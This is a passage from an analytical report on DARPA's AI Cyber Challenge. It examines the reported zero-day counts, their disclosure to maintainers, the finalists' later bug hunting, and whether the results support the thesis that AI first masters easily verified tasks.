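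The $152 figure is also hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues' tables imply about 430 successful submissions (203 PoVs, 99 patches, 91 bundles and about 38 SARIF verdicts). Dividing $359,000 by 430 gives about $830, whereas an average of $152 would require about 2,360 successes. The organisers may have counted duplicate crashes, of which Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200, but DARPA has not explained the calculation.

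DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies usually pay bounties for flaws that matter to them, in software where nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find. The $152 excludes the millions of dollars spent developing the systems, the work of writing harnesses, and the time someone would need to check each patch before using it.

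The average of 45 minutes per patch has similar limits. DARPA does not say whether it measured the time from when the challenge opened or from when the system found the bug. If the average covers only patches that worked, it leaves out the 20 planted flaws that no team repaired, which would presumably have taken longest.

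## What were the zero-days, and what happened to them afterwards?

Each of the seven finalists found at least one zero-day, the competition's term for a crash that a harness could reach and that the organisers had not planted, whether or not an attacker could use it. Zhang and colleagues count 25 of them in ten projects. A security company later reproduced 27 before reporting them to the software's maintainers. The maintainers had already fixed some, and others fell outside what the projects treat as security problems.

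### One, 18, 25 and 27

The semifinal produced one zero-day, a bug in SQLite, which Carney's award-ceremony slides list only as a bug in C. The slides list 18 zero-days for the final. The figure of 27 comes from *Hack to the Future*, an account of the disclosure process by Woeste, a staff member at the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which managed the process.

| Round and source | Zero-days | In C | In Java | Patched by a competing system |
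|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, Carney | 1 | 1 | 0 | Not given |
| Final, Carney | 18 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| Final, Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Final, Woeste | 27 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Woeste explains why the totals differ, but timing is one of several likely reasons. Carney announced his figure in August 2025, about five weeks after the round ended, and marked the details as pending until disclosure was complete. Zhang and colleagues worked later from a database that the organisers kept updating.

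The totals also depend on how people group crashes. Suppose a parser has one function that reads lists and another that reads the items in a list, and each calls the other. If nothing limits how deeply lists can nest, a hostile file can make the program run out of stack, the memory that tracks unfinished function calls. The crash report shows whichever function was running when the stack ran out, so one missing limit can look like two bugs until someone reads the code. For a zero-day, the organisers had no patch of their own to test whether the crashes had the same cause.

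The distinction between planted and real flaws was also less clear than the totals imply. According to Zhang and colleagues, a few of the 63 "planted" vulnerabilities were real bugs that the organisers found while preparing the challenges. Carney's slides mark one of the six C zero-days as a "replay" in systemd but don't define the term. If it means that a system rediscovered a known bug, 17 of the August zero-days were new.

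Lacrosse's results may be an example of this overlap. Its system demonstrated only one vulnerability, which was on the organisers' list, yet Carney gave the team an award for discovering a real-world vulnerability. That flaw may have been one of the real bugs on the list, though the system may instead have found a zero-day that earned no points.

It is harder to tell which projects the 27 were found in. Woeste names six: curl, shadowsocks-libev, HertzBeat, the colour-management library Little CMS, the Mongoose web server, and healthcare-data-harmonization, a tool for converting medical records between formats. Zhang and colleagues count ten. Woeste also discusses findings in Apache POI, which is not among her six, so her list is probably incomplete. She may also have counted something that Zhang and colleagues left out, such as a finding in a challenge that the organisers did not score.

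### Fewer repairs than for planted flaws

The systems patched 12 of the 25 zero-days, or 48%, compared with 80% of the planted flaws they found. All 11 patches Carney announced were in Java. No system had repaired any of the six zero-days in C, and his slides give no reason.

Carney also notes that three of the 11 patches came without a PoV. Some system must still have had a crashing input, because under the scoring rules a patch counted only if it stopped a known crash. Presumably one system wrote the patch after reading the code and another supplied the input that confirmed it. Theori's system may have written all three, since Team Atlanta credits it with three correct patches made without a PoV.

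These patches were also tested less rigorously than patches for planted flaws, because the only crashing inputs came from the teams. Zhang and colleagues had reviewers read the laboratory agents' patches, but they do not report doing the same for these 12.

### What kinds of bug they were

Zhang and colleagues' list of zero-days gives the type of crash for all ten of the bugs in C:

| Type of crash | Number | What it can lead to |
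|---|---|---|
| Signed integer overflow | 4 | Often nothing, but a wrong size or position can cause a buffer overflow later |
| Buffer overflow | 2 | Anything from a crash to an attacker taking control of the program |
| Abort | 2 | The program stops itself |
| Memory leak | 1 | A program that runs for weeks may slowly run out of memory |
| Unspecified memory fault | 1 | Depends on the cause |

At most three of the ten are direct reports of the kind of memory error that attackers have traditionally used to take over programs. The memory leak would be harmless in a tool that reads one file and exits, but it could matter in a server, depending on how much memory each request leaks and how often an attacker can repeat the request.

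Several of the 15 Java zero-days were exhausted memory or runaway recursion. The method below, which counts how many opening brackets a document starts with, has the recursion problem:

```java
int depth(Reader in) throws IOException {
    if (in.read() != '[') return 0;
    return 1 + depth(in);
}
```

Each bracket makes the method call itself again, and every unfinished call takes up stack space. A file of a million brackets is only a megabyte, but it would normally use up Java's default stack. Java then raises an error, and Jazzer reports a finding.

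The impact depends on the program that uses the code. A person converting one document on a laptop sees an error message. A web server that handles each request in a separate thread usually loses only that request. Running out of memory is more serious for the server, because its threads share memory and one malicious document can disrupt everyone's requests.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Woeste gives severity ratings for the 25 or the 27 vulnerabilities. The phrase "real-world vulnerability" on Carney's slides therefore suggests more than the published evidence supports.

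The Java projects produced 60% of the zero-days from about an eighth of the code. Zhang and colleagues report 1.2 million lines in the ten Java projects and 8.4 million in the fourteen C projects, with Wireshark making up more than half of the C code. Java programmers may make more mistakes of this kind, or fewer of the Java projects may have been fuzzed before. The organisers added some projects to Google's OSS-Fuzz service for the contest, and the first serious fuzzing of a program tends to find easy bugs.

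### Checking the crashes again

After the final, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body that was advising DARPA, asked OSTIF to handle the real bugs. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a security company with long experience of fuzzing open-source code, to confirm every bug before a maintainer heard about it. Woeste says the aim was to distinguish these reports from the many low-quality ones maintainers already receive.

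Ada Logics had the crashing inputs, but according to Woeste, confirming the bugs still took several rounds of testing, and meetings with the teams and with Kudu Dynamics, the contractor that helped to run the contest. The engineers eventually reproduced all 27 candidates, which is good evidence that the crashes accepted by the competition's check were not flukes. But this evidence comes from the organisation that did the work, and Woeste does not say whether anyone had removed weaker candidates before the list reached 27.

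A crash in the competition's copy of a program may not be a bug in the original program, because the organisers altered the code to plant flaws. For example, if they planted a flaw by raising a limit on name lengths from 16 to 1,000 bytes, a system might also find a crash in a different function that relied on the old limit. The organisers didn't plant that crash deliberately, but it would not exist in the real project. Someone therefore has to repeat the test on the project's own code, and on a current version in case the bug has since gone.

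The harness can also be at fault. all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, now called FuzzingBrain after its system, has published the questions it asks about each crash in its later work. It checks that the harness's logic is correct and that the harness calls the software's functions properly, starts from the right entry point, and does not cross a security boundary artificially. The last check tests whether an outsider could supply the input in real life, since a harness may call an internal function that otherwise receives only data the program has already checked.

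Even a real crash, reached fairly, may not be a security bug by the project's own standards. Projects often publish a threat model, which describes the attacks they try to prevent. Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, tells its users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents". An exception is Java's usual way to signal an error, and a program that calls POI is supposed to catch it. Woeste therefore says that findings based on exceptions were not issues for POI.

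The rule needs some interpretation because Java classes a stack overflow or exhausted memory as an "error", which is formally different from an "exception". Many programs that catch exceptions do not catch errors. A strict reader could say that POI's warning does not cover errors. A maintainer might answer that the intention is obvious, and a sanitizer cannot determine which reading is right.

Woeste's main lesson is that future systems should check their findings against a project's documentation before reporting them. Developers are already building tools that use language models to do this. Such a tool could save maintainers a lot of reading, but its verdict would depend on how it interpreted the document, so nobody could confirm it by re-running an input.

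### What the maintainers did

Ada Logics and its partners privately sent each project the crashing input and advice on how to repair the bug. They kept the details secret until the project released a fix or a standard period of 90 days had passed, according to Zhang and colleagues, who report that the group disclosed all the zero-days in this way. In several cases the group also sent the project a patch written by a competing system, but Woeste does not say whether any maintainer accepted one.

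Some projects had fixed their bugs before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this is probably because AIxCC teams had already contributed their fuzzing harnesses to the projects, and those harnesses found the same crashes again. OSS-Fuzz had found another of the bugs before the competition systems did, but the project had not yet fixed it.

If Woeste is right about the harnesses, ordinary fuzzing was enough to find some of the zero-days once a harness reached the right code.

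Neither Woeste nor Zhang and colleagues report how many of the 27 bugs the maintainers fixed or how many they rejected, and neither account gives CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. OSTIF collected the projects' opinions of the competition and the disclosure process, but Woeste does not report what they were. Some of the bugs may well have CVE numbers or public fixes, but readers cannot match them to the competition from these two accounts.

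### What unplanted bugs prove

The zero-days avoid several problems with the planted flaws. No organiser wrote them, so they could not contain an odd protocol or the word "flag" to attract a model's attention. Organisers also did not choose them for being easy or for making a good test of patching. The systems could not know which bugs were planted, so a zero-day is evidence of what they do when nobody has planted a bug for them to find.

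The organisers deliberately included at least eight scored challenges that had no planted flaw, so that systems could look for zero-days. In two of them, the code change under examination was 3,200 lines long, in the image library libavif, and more than a million lines long, in Mongoose. The changes that contained planted flaws were at most 1,407 lines long.

A zero-day had to pass the same crash check as a planted flaw, so the 25 zero-days exclude the same kinds of bug, such as missing permission checks. We also can't calculate a success rate from them, because nobody knows how many crashes the systems missed.

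Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same method could in principle estimate the total number of zero-days. If one system found ten zero-days and a second found eight, four of them the same, then the second system found 40% of what the first one found. If it also found 40% of all the zero-days, there are about 20 in total. Zhang and colleagues record which team found which zero-day, so this calculation is possible, though they don't attempt it. The answer would probably be too low, because the seven systems ran similar fuzzers on the same harnesses and would tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones.

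The zero-days also cannot show how much language models added, because nobody knows which of the 25 would have been missed by ordinary fuzzing. The laboratory fuzzing skipped every harness that did not lead to a planted flaw, including HertzBeat's, and each run stopped early once it had found all the planted flaws in its harness.

### Bug hunting after the contest

After August 2025, the finalists kept using their systems on software they chose themselves. FuzzingBrain has published the most detailed list. By February 2026 the team had reported 62 bugs in 26 projects, and by its own count maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36.

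The team's method differs from the one it used in the competition. A language model reads a project and writes new harnesses. Fuzzers then run those harnesses with AddressSanitizer, typically for more than 20 hours per target, and the team checks each crash with its four questions before reporting it. The model's main contribution is writing harnesses that reach code earlier fuzzing had not.

One zero-day was in simdutf, a text-conversion library that the JavaScript runtimes Node.js and Bun depend on. Its `convert_utf16_to_utf8_safe` function could read past the end of a buffer. The maintainers released a fix in version 7.7.2. Another was in Apache Avro, a data format common in large data systems. A file could declare a block with a negative length and crash the program that tried to reserve memory for it. The Avro maintainers fixed that bug too.

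Apache PDFBox accepted repairs for three crashes, including one where the program tried to access a position outside an array. Java reports this as an exception, the kind of failure the POI project tells its users to expect. So the same sort of crash can count as a fixed vulnerability in PDFBox and as normal behaviour in POI, another Apache document library.

FuzzingBrain's list includes eight bugs in PDFBox, Mongoose, curl and libxml2, four projects that were in the final. Some of these bugs may be newer than the code used there, and others may be in code that the competition's harnesses could not reach. Either way, the 25 zero-days were not the only bugs in those projects.

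The team rated 22 of the 62 bugs critical or high in severity, but it assigned the ratings itself. It rated a memory error in the directory service OpenLDAP as high on the grounds that some organisations load the affected type of file from untrusted sources. The risk is much smaller where only an administrator loads such files. Two of the six bugs listed for the printing system CUPS are in functions called `fuzz_array` and `fuzz_ppd_gen_conflicts`. Those names suggest that the faults were in test harnesses, which would have scored nothing in the competition.

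FuzzingBrain also claims a false-positive rate below 5%, or at most three of the 62 reports. But maintainers had not confirmed 19 of the reports, so the claim depends partly on the team's own judgment. The 43 confirmations are better evidence because they came from people outside the team.

Two other finalists have published totals through OpenSSF. Team Atlanta reported 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP and the U-Boot boot loader. According to Woeste, maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more, for a confirmed share of 68%, close to FuzzingBrain's 69%. 42-b3yond-6ug reported twelve vulnerabilities in and around the Linux kernel and ten in other programs.

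Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS, a framework that came out of the competition. The finalists had published their systems, but many depended on the contest's servers and were hard to run elsewhere. OSS-CRS lets a developer run any compatible system on any project in the OSS-Fuzz format, set a spending limit, and combine several systems in one search (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). OpenSSF adopted it in April 2026.

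The team behind the framework also read 630 AI-written patches and judged 20% to 40% of them wrong, though all the wrong ones had passed automatic checks. Pooling patches from several agents and selecting the most promising did at least as well as the best single agent, but it did not eliminate wrong patches. Diecks concludes that a person still has to review the patches.

### The 83 bugs found for prize money

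DARPA and its partner ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million for finalists who applied their systems to important software after the contest. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis, by the time this scheme ended in March 2026. The site interviewed Carney but does not attribute the figure to anyone. DARPA's announcement of the prize came before the results.

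Each team could earn up to $200,000, or $1.4 million across the seven teams, and at most $10,000 for any one project. The scheme paid out $830,000, exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 vulnerabilities. This match is odd because the limit applied per project. With only about 30 projects, the total is possible only if several teams earned money for the same project. DARPA may have paid per vulnerability, or 83 may really be the number of payments. The figure shows that the scheme produced a substantial number of findings, but it can't support anything more precise.

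The 83 also cannot be added to the other totals. FuzzingBrain, Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug alone list 109 bugs, so the 83 must exclude some of those, perhaps because the prize covered only software that DARPA considered critical. FuzzingBrain and 42-b3yond-6ug both list bugs in OpenLDAP, and the same bug could be on both lists.

The teams had to change their systems for this work. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the tools now have to handle a wider range of inputs and write reports for people, whereas the competition required only data for a scoring program. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to examine the software inside medical devices, because manufacturers usually supply that software without source code.

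Operators of critical infrastructure, the users DARPA most wanted to reach, have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori told the site that it had agreements with fewer than five operators. Some did not see how such a system would work on their equipment, and others thought their own security staff were enough.

Some of the bugs found later are a type the competition could not have scored. Trail of Bits' Michael Brown told Cybersecurity Dive that AI has been particularly useful for logic bugs, where a program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing. FuzzingBrain's list has two likely examples. curl could reuse one user's logged-in connection in a way that bypassed authentication, and a CUPS login page could redirect a user to another site. Neither bug would normally trigger AddressSanitizer. The maintainers fixed both, so their judgment served as the check in place of a crash.

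## Could any result from this competition confirm the verifiability thesis?

Results from this competition could confirm the thesis only slightly. To test whether AI masters easily checked tasks first, researchers would have to compare them with tasks that are hard to check, but the AIxCC organisers scored only tasks for which they had a check. The finalists' success fits the thesis, but it fits equally well with the view that AI is improving at every kind of task.

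### What Wei and Karpathy claimed

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Other answers are easier to produce than to check, such as a proposal that people eat bison and broccoli for their health, which would take years to test.

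From this Wei draws what he calls verifier's law. It has two parts: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
2. Checking an answer takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
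4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the answer.
5. The check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

He reasons from how neural networks learn. During training, a network produces an output, receives a score and adjusts slightly. Faster checks allow more adjustments, and more accurate checks make each one more useful.

*Verifiability* (2025), by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, makes a similar argument. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could write down its steps exactly, as with bookkeeping. Now, he argues, the best predictor is whether the job's results are verifiable, because a model can then practise. This requires that the model can start again after each attempt and make many attempts, and that an automatic process rewards the good ones. Karpathy is more explicit than Wei about which kinds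 of work advance faster, saying that mathematics and code progress rapidly while creative and strategic work lags.

Karpathy has since qualified the thesis, according to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He thinks AI will eventually automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the order, but that progress also depends on what AI companies include in training. His example is the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The qualification is realistic, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because if AI fails at an easily checked task, a supporter can say that no company trained a model for it.

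### How well the two checks fit the description

The table scores the competition's checks on PoVs and on patches against both lists.

| Property | Check on a PoV | Check on a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on good answers (Wei) | Yes about the crash, less about its importance | Partial, since reviewers can disagree about a repair |
| Takes seconds (Wei) | Yes, once the program is built | No, every patch needs a new build |
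| Many checks at once (Wei) | Yes | Yes, at a higher cost |
| Tracks real quality (Wei) | Closely for crashes, loosely for security | Loosely, since many wrong patches pass |
| Ranks answers (Wei) | No, though fuzzers have a partial substitute | Barely |
| Can start again (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes |
| Many attempts (Karpathy) | Yes | Fewer |
| Automatic reward (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes, but wrong patches can earn it |

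The PoV check fits the thesis well, except that it cannot rank answers, because an input either crashes the program or doesn't. Fuzzers partly get round this by keeping inputs that reach new code, but those inputs aren't necessarily closer to causing a crash. Wei points out that a trainer can turn yes-or-no results into a scale by averaging over many problems. A model that crashes 40 out of 100 practice programs is better than one that crashes 30. This helps in training a model, but it doesn't help a system stuck on a single bug.

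The patch check was slower and much less accurate than the PoV check, and it relied on information that competing systems did not have. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task supplied with tests, from problems that people can check only with privileged information, such as an answer key. A system could run the whole PoV check itself. It could also test a patch against its own crashing inputs, but only the organisers held the rivals' inputs and some of the functional tests, which worked like an answer key.

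### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that verifiability matters may mean any of three things. One is that checks help developers train better models. Another is that checks help a model at run time by filtering its attempts. The third, the verifiability thesis, is that AI masters easily checked tasks before other tasks. Any of the three could be true without the others.

The competition has only one clear case of a check used for training. DARPA first allowed custom models in the final, which Trail of Bits thought might be the most significant policy change. DARPA's scoring guide required teams to publish the models and banned "pre-baking", or building a model that worked like a lookup table from software projects to their vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that two teams fine-tuned open-source models, training them further for this work. Only Team Atlanta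 used one in the final.

Team Atlanta's retrieval model chose which code a patch-writing model should see. A patch writer that sees too little code may produce a patch that doesn't compile, while one that sees too much wastes money on irrelevant code. To repair `store_name`, the retrieval model might ask for the functions that call it and the data structure that holds the name. Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes how the team trained this model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the resulting patch compiled and fixed the vulnerability. This is the kind of training Wei describes. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much the model contributed to Team Atlanta's score.

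Most teams had little reason to try this. According to Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning was costly and uncertain, and training data was hard to get, so prompting a commercial model was safer. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies may well have trained their models on automatically checked code, but we can't tell from the competition's data how much of the models' skill came from that training.

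Run-time checks, by contrast, were central to every system. all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain's system had 23 strategies, and 42-b3yond-6ug's tried 16 combinations of prompt contents and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Trying many approaches is useful only if the system can identify which attempts worked.

Testing each attempt can greatly raise a system's chance of success without any change to the model. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's input crashes a program in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. If a system makes 50 attempts and tests each one, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If it cannot test them, it has to choose one blindly, and its chance is still 5%.

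A check that accepts wrong answers limits this benefit. Suppose 20% of a model's patches are right, 15% are wrong but pass the check, and 65% fail it. A system that retries until a patch passes ends up with a right one 20 times in 35, or 57% of the time. Making more attempts doesn't change that figure.

Where systems had no crash to test, they had to use weaker filters. Five teams' systems listed suspicious places in the code before trying to prove or patch any bugs. Theori's ranked these candidates partly by the probability the model assigned to its own answer, while Shellphish's and Lacrosse's took weighted votes from several tools or models. These methods helped the systems choose which candidates to pursue, but could not confirm that a bug was real.

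The competition is therefore good evidence that teams can build useful systems by generating many answers and filtering them. Nobody ran a finalist's system with its checks switched off, so the size of the benefit from filtering is unknown.

A system can also gain from filtering without learning anything that carries over to the next problem. Wei notes that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions to mathematical and engineering problems by guessing and checking, can "overfit" to a single problem. This would be a fault in ordinary machine learning, but it doesn't matter here as long as the solution is valuable. Similarly, an input that crashes Wireshark is valuable even if finding it doesn't help the system with other problems.

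### What a test of the order would need

The tasks in such a test would have to differ in how easy they are to check. A researcher might compare the missing length check in `store_name`, which a sanitizer detects, with a missing permission check in a hospital records program, which causes no crash.

The researcher would also have to choose a way to measure checkability before seeing the results. Someone could call the competition's patch check strong, because software did most of the judging within minutes, or weak, because many wrong patches passed. If supporters of the thesis can choose the label afterwards, they can credit good patching to a strong check and blame bad patching on a weak one. Neither Wei nor Karpathy gives a scale that would prevent this, although Wei's word "proportional" seems to require one.

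The tasks would also have to be similarly difficult. If AI finds the overflow but misses the permission flaw, the reason may be that the overflow is visible in one line, while recognizing the permission flaw requires knowing the hospital's rules. The time experienced reviewers need to find each flaw would be only a rough measure of difficulty, because reviewers have also had more practice with bugs that cause crashes.

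Even tasks of similar difficulty can differ in how much training material they have. Public code is plentiful, and companies earn money from models that write it, so models might have become good at code early even if nobody could run it. Karpathy's point about what companies include in training makes the effects of data and commercial incentive harder to separate from the effect of checkability.

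Researchers could keep the difficulty equal by testing two groups of systems on the same flaws and withholding the harnesses and sanitizers from one group. That would be a good experiment, but it would measure how much checks help at run time, not which tasks AI masters first.

### How the organisers selected checkable tasks

DARPA listed automatic evaluation as the first objective in its draft rules of December 2023, explaining that "AIxCC is an automated competition. Thus, scoring must also be automated." As a result, later decisions excluded from scoring any flaw that caused no crash and anything found in the five challenges without harnesses. According to the scoring guide, those five would never run at the same time as a scored challenge, so a system that worked on them would not lose scoring time.

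The task of judging static-analysis warnings was also verifiable, although systems had to give an opinion instead of producing a crash. Under the guide, every correct warning described a crash that a harness could reach and a sanitizer could detect, and the organisers held back a crashing input for each. The judges could therefore easily check answers that were hard for the systems to check themselves.

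The organisers also dropped a measure of patch quality that was hard to check. The last of six "areas of excellence" in the draft rules was whether human maintainers would be likely to accept a patch. DARPA admitted that this was difficult to measure objectively and proposed using linters, programs that flag untidy or suspicious code, as a substitute. A patch that passed them would earn a 5% bonus, but the final's scoring formula does not include it. According to the guide for the final, the organisers also considered recognising patches that barely slowed the software down, but without awarding points, because they regarded scoring such qualities as subjective or outside the competition's focus.

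These were sensible choices for a contest with prize money, where losing teams might dispute a judge's opinion. They also removed the comparison needed to test the thesis, because a system that was good at finding permission flaws would have earned the same score for them as a system that found none.

Wei's evidence has a similar problem. He says it is easy to believe verifier's law because most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has so far solved them. He also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Suppose there are 100 popular benchmarks, of which 95 are easy to check and five are hard, and AI has solved 80% of each kind. Then 76 of the 80 solved benchmarks, or 95%, are easy to check, even though checkability made no difference. To test whether checkability matters, we would need the success rate on the hard-to-check benchmarks, and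 the example has only five.

Wei observes that people can also make a task much easier to verify through preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of test cases. The AIxCC organisers did this when they planted flaws with known crashing inputs and wrote extra functional tests. It is hard to check whether someone has found the security flaws in a program, so the organisers replaced that task with finding inputs that crash particular harnesses. The finalists' results are evidence about this narrower task.

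### The inference with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change someone's mind. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a reader is undecided between the verifiability thesis and a rival, which is that AI is improving at every kind of task whether or not anyone can easily check it. The reader gives each a probability of 0.50. Success in the competition would be likely under both, say 0.90 under the thesis and 0.85 under general improvement. The reader's belief in the thesis after a success should be:

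```
P(thesis | success) = (0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.85)
                    = 0.450 / 0.875
                    = 0.51
```

The belief barely changes. If researchers had also given the systems a second task that was just as difficult but hard to check, failure on it might have a probability of 0.80 under the thesis and 0.20 under general improvement. The table shows how each possible outcome would change the belief from a starting value of 0.50.

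| Outcome | Probability under the thesis | Probability under general improvement | Belief in the thesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the checkable task | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Failure on the checkable task | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Failure on the hard-to-check twin | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Success on the hard-to-check twin | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A reader would need about 25 independent successes on checkable tasks to become as confident in the thesis (0.80) as one failure on the twin would make them. The 54 planted flaws that the finalists found count as fewer than 54 independent successes, because the same seven systems found them in the same week, using similar models and the same check. Most of what made one success likely therefore made the others likely too.

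The result depends heavily on the 0.85. Someone who thought that general improvement gave AI only an even chance of success would move from 0.50 to 0.64. Laboratory tests give a reason to put the chance higher, since ordinary fuzzing found about half of the planted flaws and a general coding agent repaired about half. But nobody knew those figures when the contest began, and a reader who was surprised by the results has some reason to change their mind further.

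### Did the thesis take a risk?

A supporter could reply that the thesis might have failed this test and did not. The PoV check has most of the five properties on Wei's list, and he expects AI to solve every solvable problem with all five within a few years. If seven well-funded teams had found only three or four of the planted flaws, supporters would have had to explain why. Failure was a real possibility, since systems had found only 37% of the flaws in the semifinal.

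The thesis does deserve some credit for this, but mostly relative to the sceptical view that AI cannot yet find and repair flaws in real software without human help. Suppose success has a probability of 0.10 under the sceptical view, a number that is also invented.

| View | Belief before | Probability of success | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability thesis | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
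| General improvement | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Scepticism | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Belief in the thesis rises from 0.40 to 0.50, but belief in general improvement rises almost as much, and the thesis is still only 1.06 times as likely as its closest rival. The competition provides strong evidence against the sceptics' view but very little for deciding between the two remaining views.

The competition was also a weaker test of the thesis than it seems, because a supporter could have explained a failure in several ways. Wei's law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and nobody can be sure in advance which those are. His "next few years" had also barely begun when the final took place. For example, no finalist triggered either of the two curl flaws, although a system could have quickly checked a crashing input for either one. A critic could call these flaws counterexamples, but a supporter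 could say that AI will solve such problems soon.

Karpathy's essay also came after the results. Willison (2025) quoted it on 16 November 2025, three months after DARPA announced the winners. Karpathy and Wei may have held their views for years, and neither text mentions AIxCC, but a prediction made before the scored round that named the tasks and a date would have been a much stricter test.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge had machine checks too

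DARPA's earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, also used an automatic scoring algorithm. It ended in 2016, before large language models were available.

In 2016, anyone could have used AddressSanitizer, published in 2012, to check whether a system had found a memory error in a real C program. The check was fast, automatic and accurate, but no system could read a large codebase, build an elaborate input such as a PDF with a form inside it, and then write a repair.

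Between 2016 and 2025 the crash check changed much less than the systems using it, so an easy check was not enough to bring strong automation and cannot explain why that automation arrived when it did. A supporter of the thesis could reasonably answer that a check helps only when a model is good enough to learn from it, and that Karpathy's claim is about neural networks trained against a reward, not about computers in general. But then better models have to explain the timing, as they do in the general-improvement account.

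In the years between, Google's OSS-Fuzz and similar services used the check to find bugs in real projects, and in the laboratory tests fuzzing alone found most of the planted C flaws. Fuzzers learn very little from one program to the next, but they make an enormous number of guesses, each of which takes little compute. This history fits the claim that checks help at run time. That claim seems to hold for any method that can generate many attempts, with or without AI.

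The same history could provide evidence about the order in which AI masters tasks only if we also knew how quickly AI improved over those years at security work that is hard to verify, such as spotting a missing permission check or judging whether a maintainer would accept a patch. If AI improved as fast at that work as at easily verified work, that would count against the thesis. The two contests differ too much to compare their scores directly, and neither awarded points for finding permission flaws or writing patches that maintainers would accept.

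## Did systems do better where the checks were stronger?

Systems mostly did better where the checks were stronger, but the comparisons inside the competition involve few cases, and each has another plausible explanation. The finalists found more flaws than they repaired, and they linked patches to crashes more reliably than to warnings. But on static-analysis warnings, the two systems that relied mainly on a language model's assessment outscored those that relied on crashes.

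The best evidence comes from outside the competition. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven repair systems, including those of the top three finalists, on the same 213 flaws. On average, the systems stopped the original crash in 83% of tasks, but their patches also passed stricter checks in only 45%.

### Finding and patching

A system could itself run nearly all of the check on a PoV, but it could test a patch only against the crashes and functional tests it had. The verifiability thesis therefore predicts more success at finding flaws than at repairing them. The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, which is consistent with the prediction.

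The comparison understates how well the systems patched, though, because a system that never triggered a flaw usually never tried to repair it. It is fairer to compare the share of planted flaws that the teams found, 86%, with the share of found flaws that they repaired, 80%. Three or four more repairs would have made the two rates about equal.

The gap in accuracy is wider. Zhang and colleagues counted 203 of 241 PoVs as accurate (84%), compared with 99 of 202 patches (49%). The scoring rules explain part of this gap, since they penalised surplus patches but not duplicate PoVs, and gave systems more reason to submit a doubtful patch than a doubtful PoV.

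In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests, repair did not depend on finding the flaws first, because the agents started with a working PoV for each one. The two agents repaired 33 and 31 flaws, and ordinary fuzzing found 34. This near tie goes against the thesis, but it is weak evidence about how good AI is at either task, because it compares a fuzzer without a language model to coding agents built on one.

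In the same tests, the automatic checks accepted many wrong patches, so by those checks alone, patching would have looked much easier than finding vulnerabilities. A weak check can therefore distort this kind of comparison by raising scores on the tasks where systems should do poorly if the thesis is right. To test the thesis, researchers have to grade the hard-to-check task more strictly than its usual check does.

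### True and false warnings

The organisers sent out 13 SARIF warnings, eight true and five false. A system can prove that a warning is true by finding an input that causes the crash it describes, but no input can prove that a warning is false. If the thesis is right, systems should therefore confirm true warnings more reliably than they reject false ones.

The teams reached their verdicts in different ways. The counts below come from Zhang and colleagues, except the number of right verdicts, which is calculated from their accuracy figures.

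| Team | Main basis for a verdict | Warnings answered | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug | A model's opinion, or a PoV if the model was unsure | 13 | 10 |
| Shellphish | A model's opinion | 12 | 9 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | A matching PoV, or a model's opinion that the warning was true | 7 | 7 |
| Team Atlanta | A matching PoV | 8 | 6 |
| Theori | A match in its list of suspected bugs | 7 | 5 |
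| Trail of Bits | A matching PoV | 1 | 1 |
| Lacrosse | A model's opinion | 0 | 0 |

Some of Zhang and colleagues' accuracy percentages are lower than this table implies, probably because a verdict that a system later replaced counted as an extra mistake.

The three teams that relied on PoVs only ever submitted the verdict "correct". When no crash matched a warning, they could not tell whether the warning was false or their search had failed, so they submitted nothing. Each could therefore get at most eight verdicts right. This limit follows from having no check for false warnings, but submitting nothing was also a design choice, and the limit doesn't measure how well those systems would have judged them.

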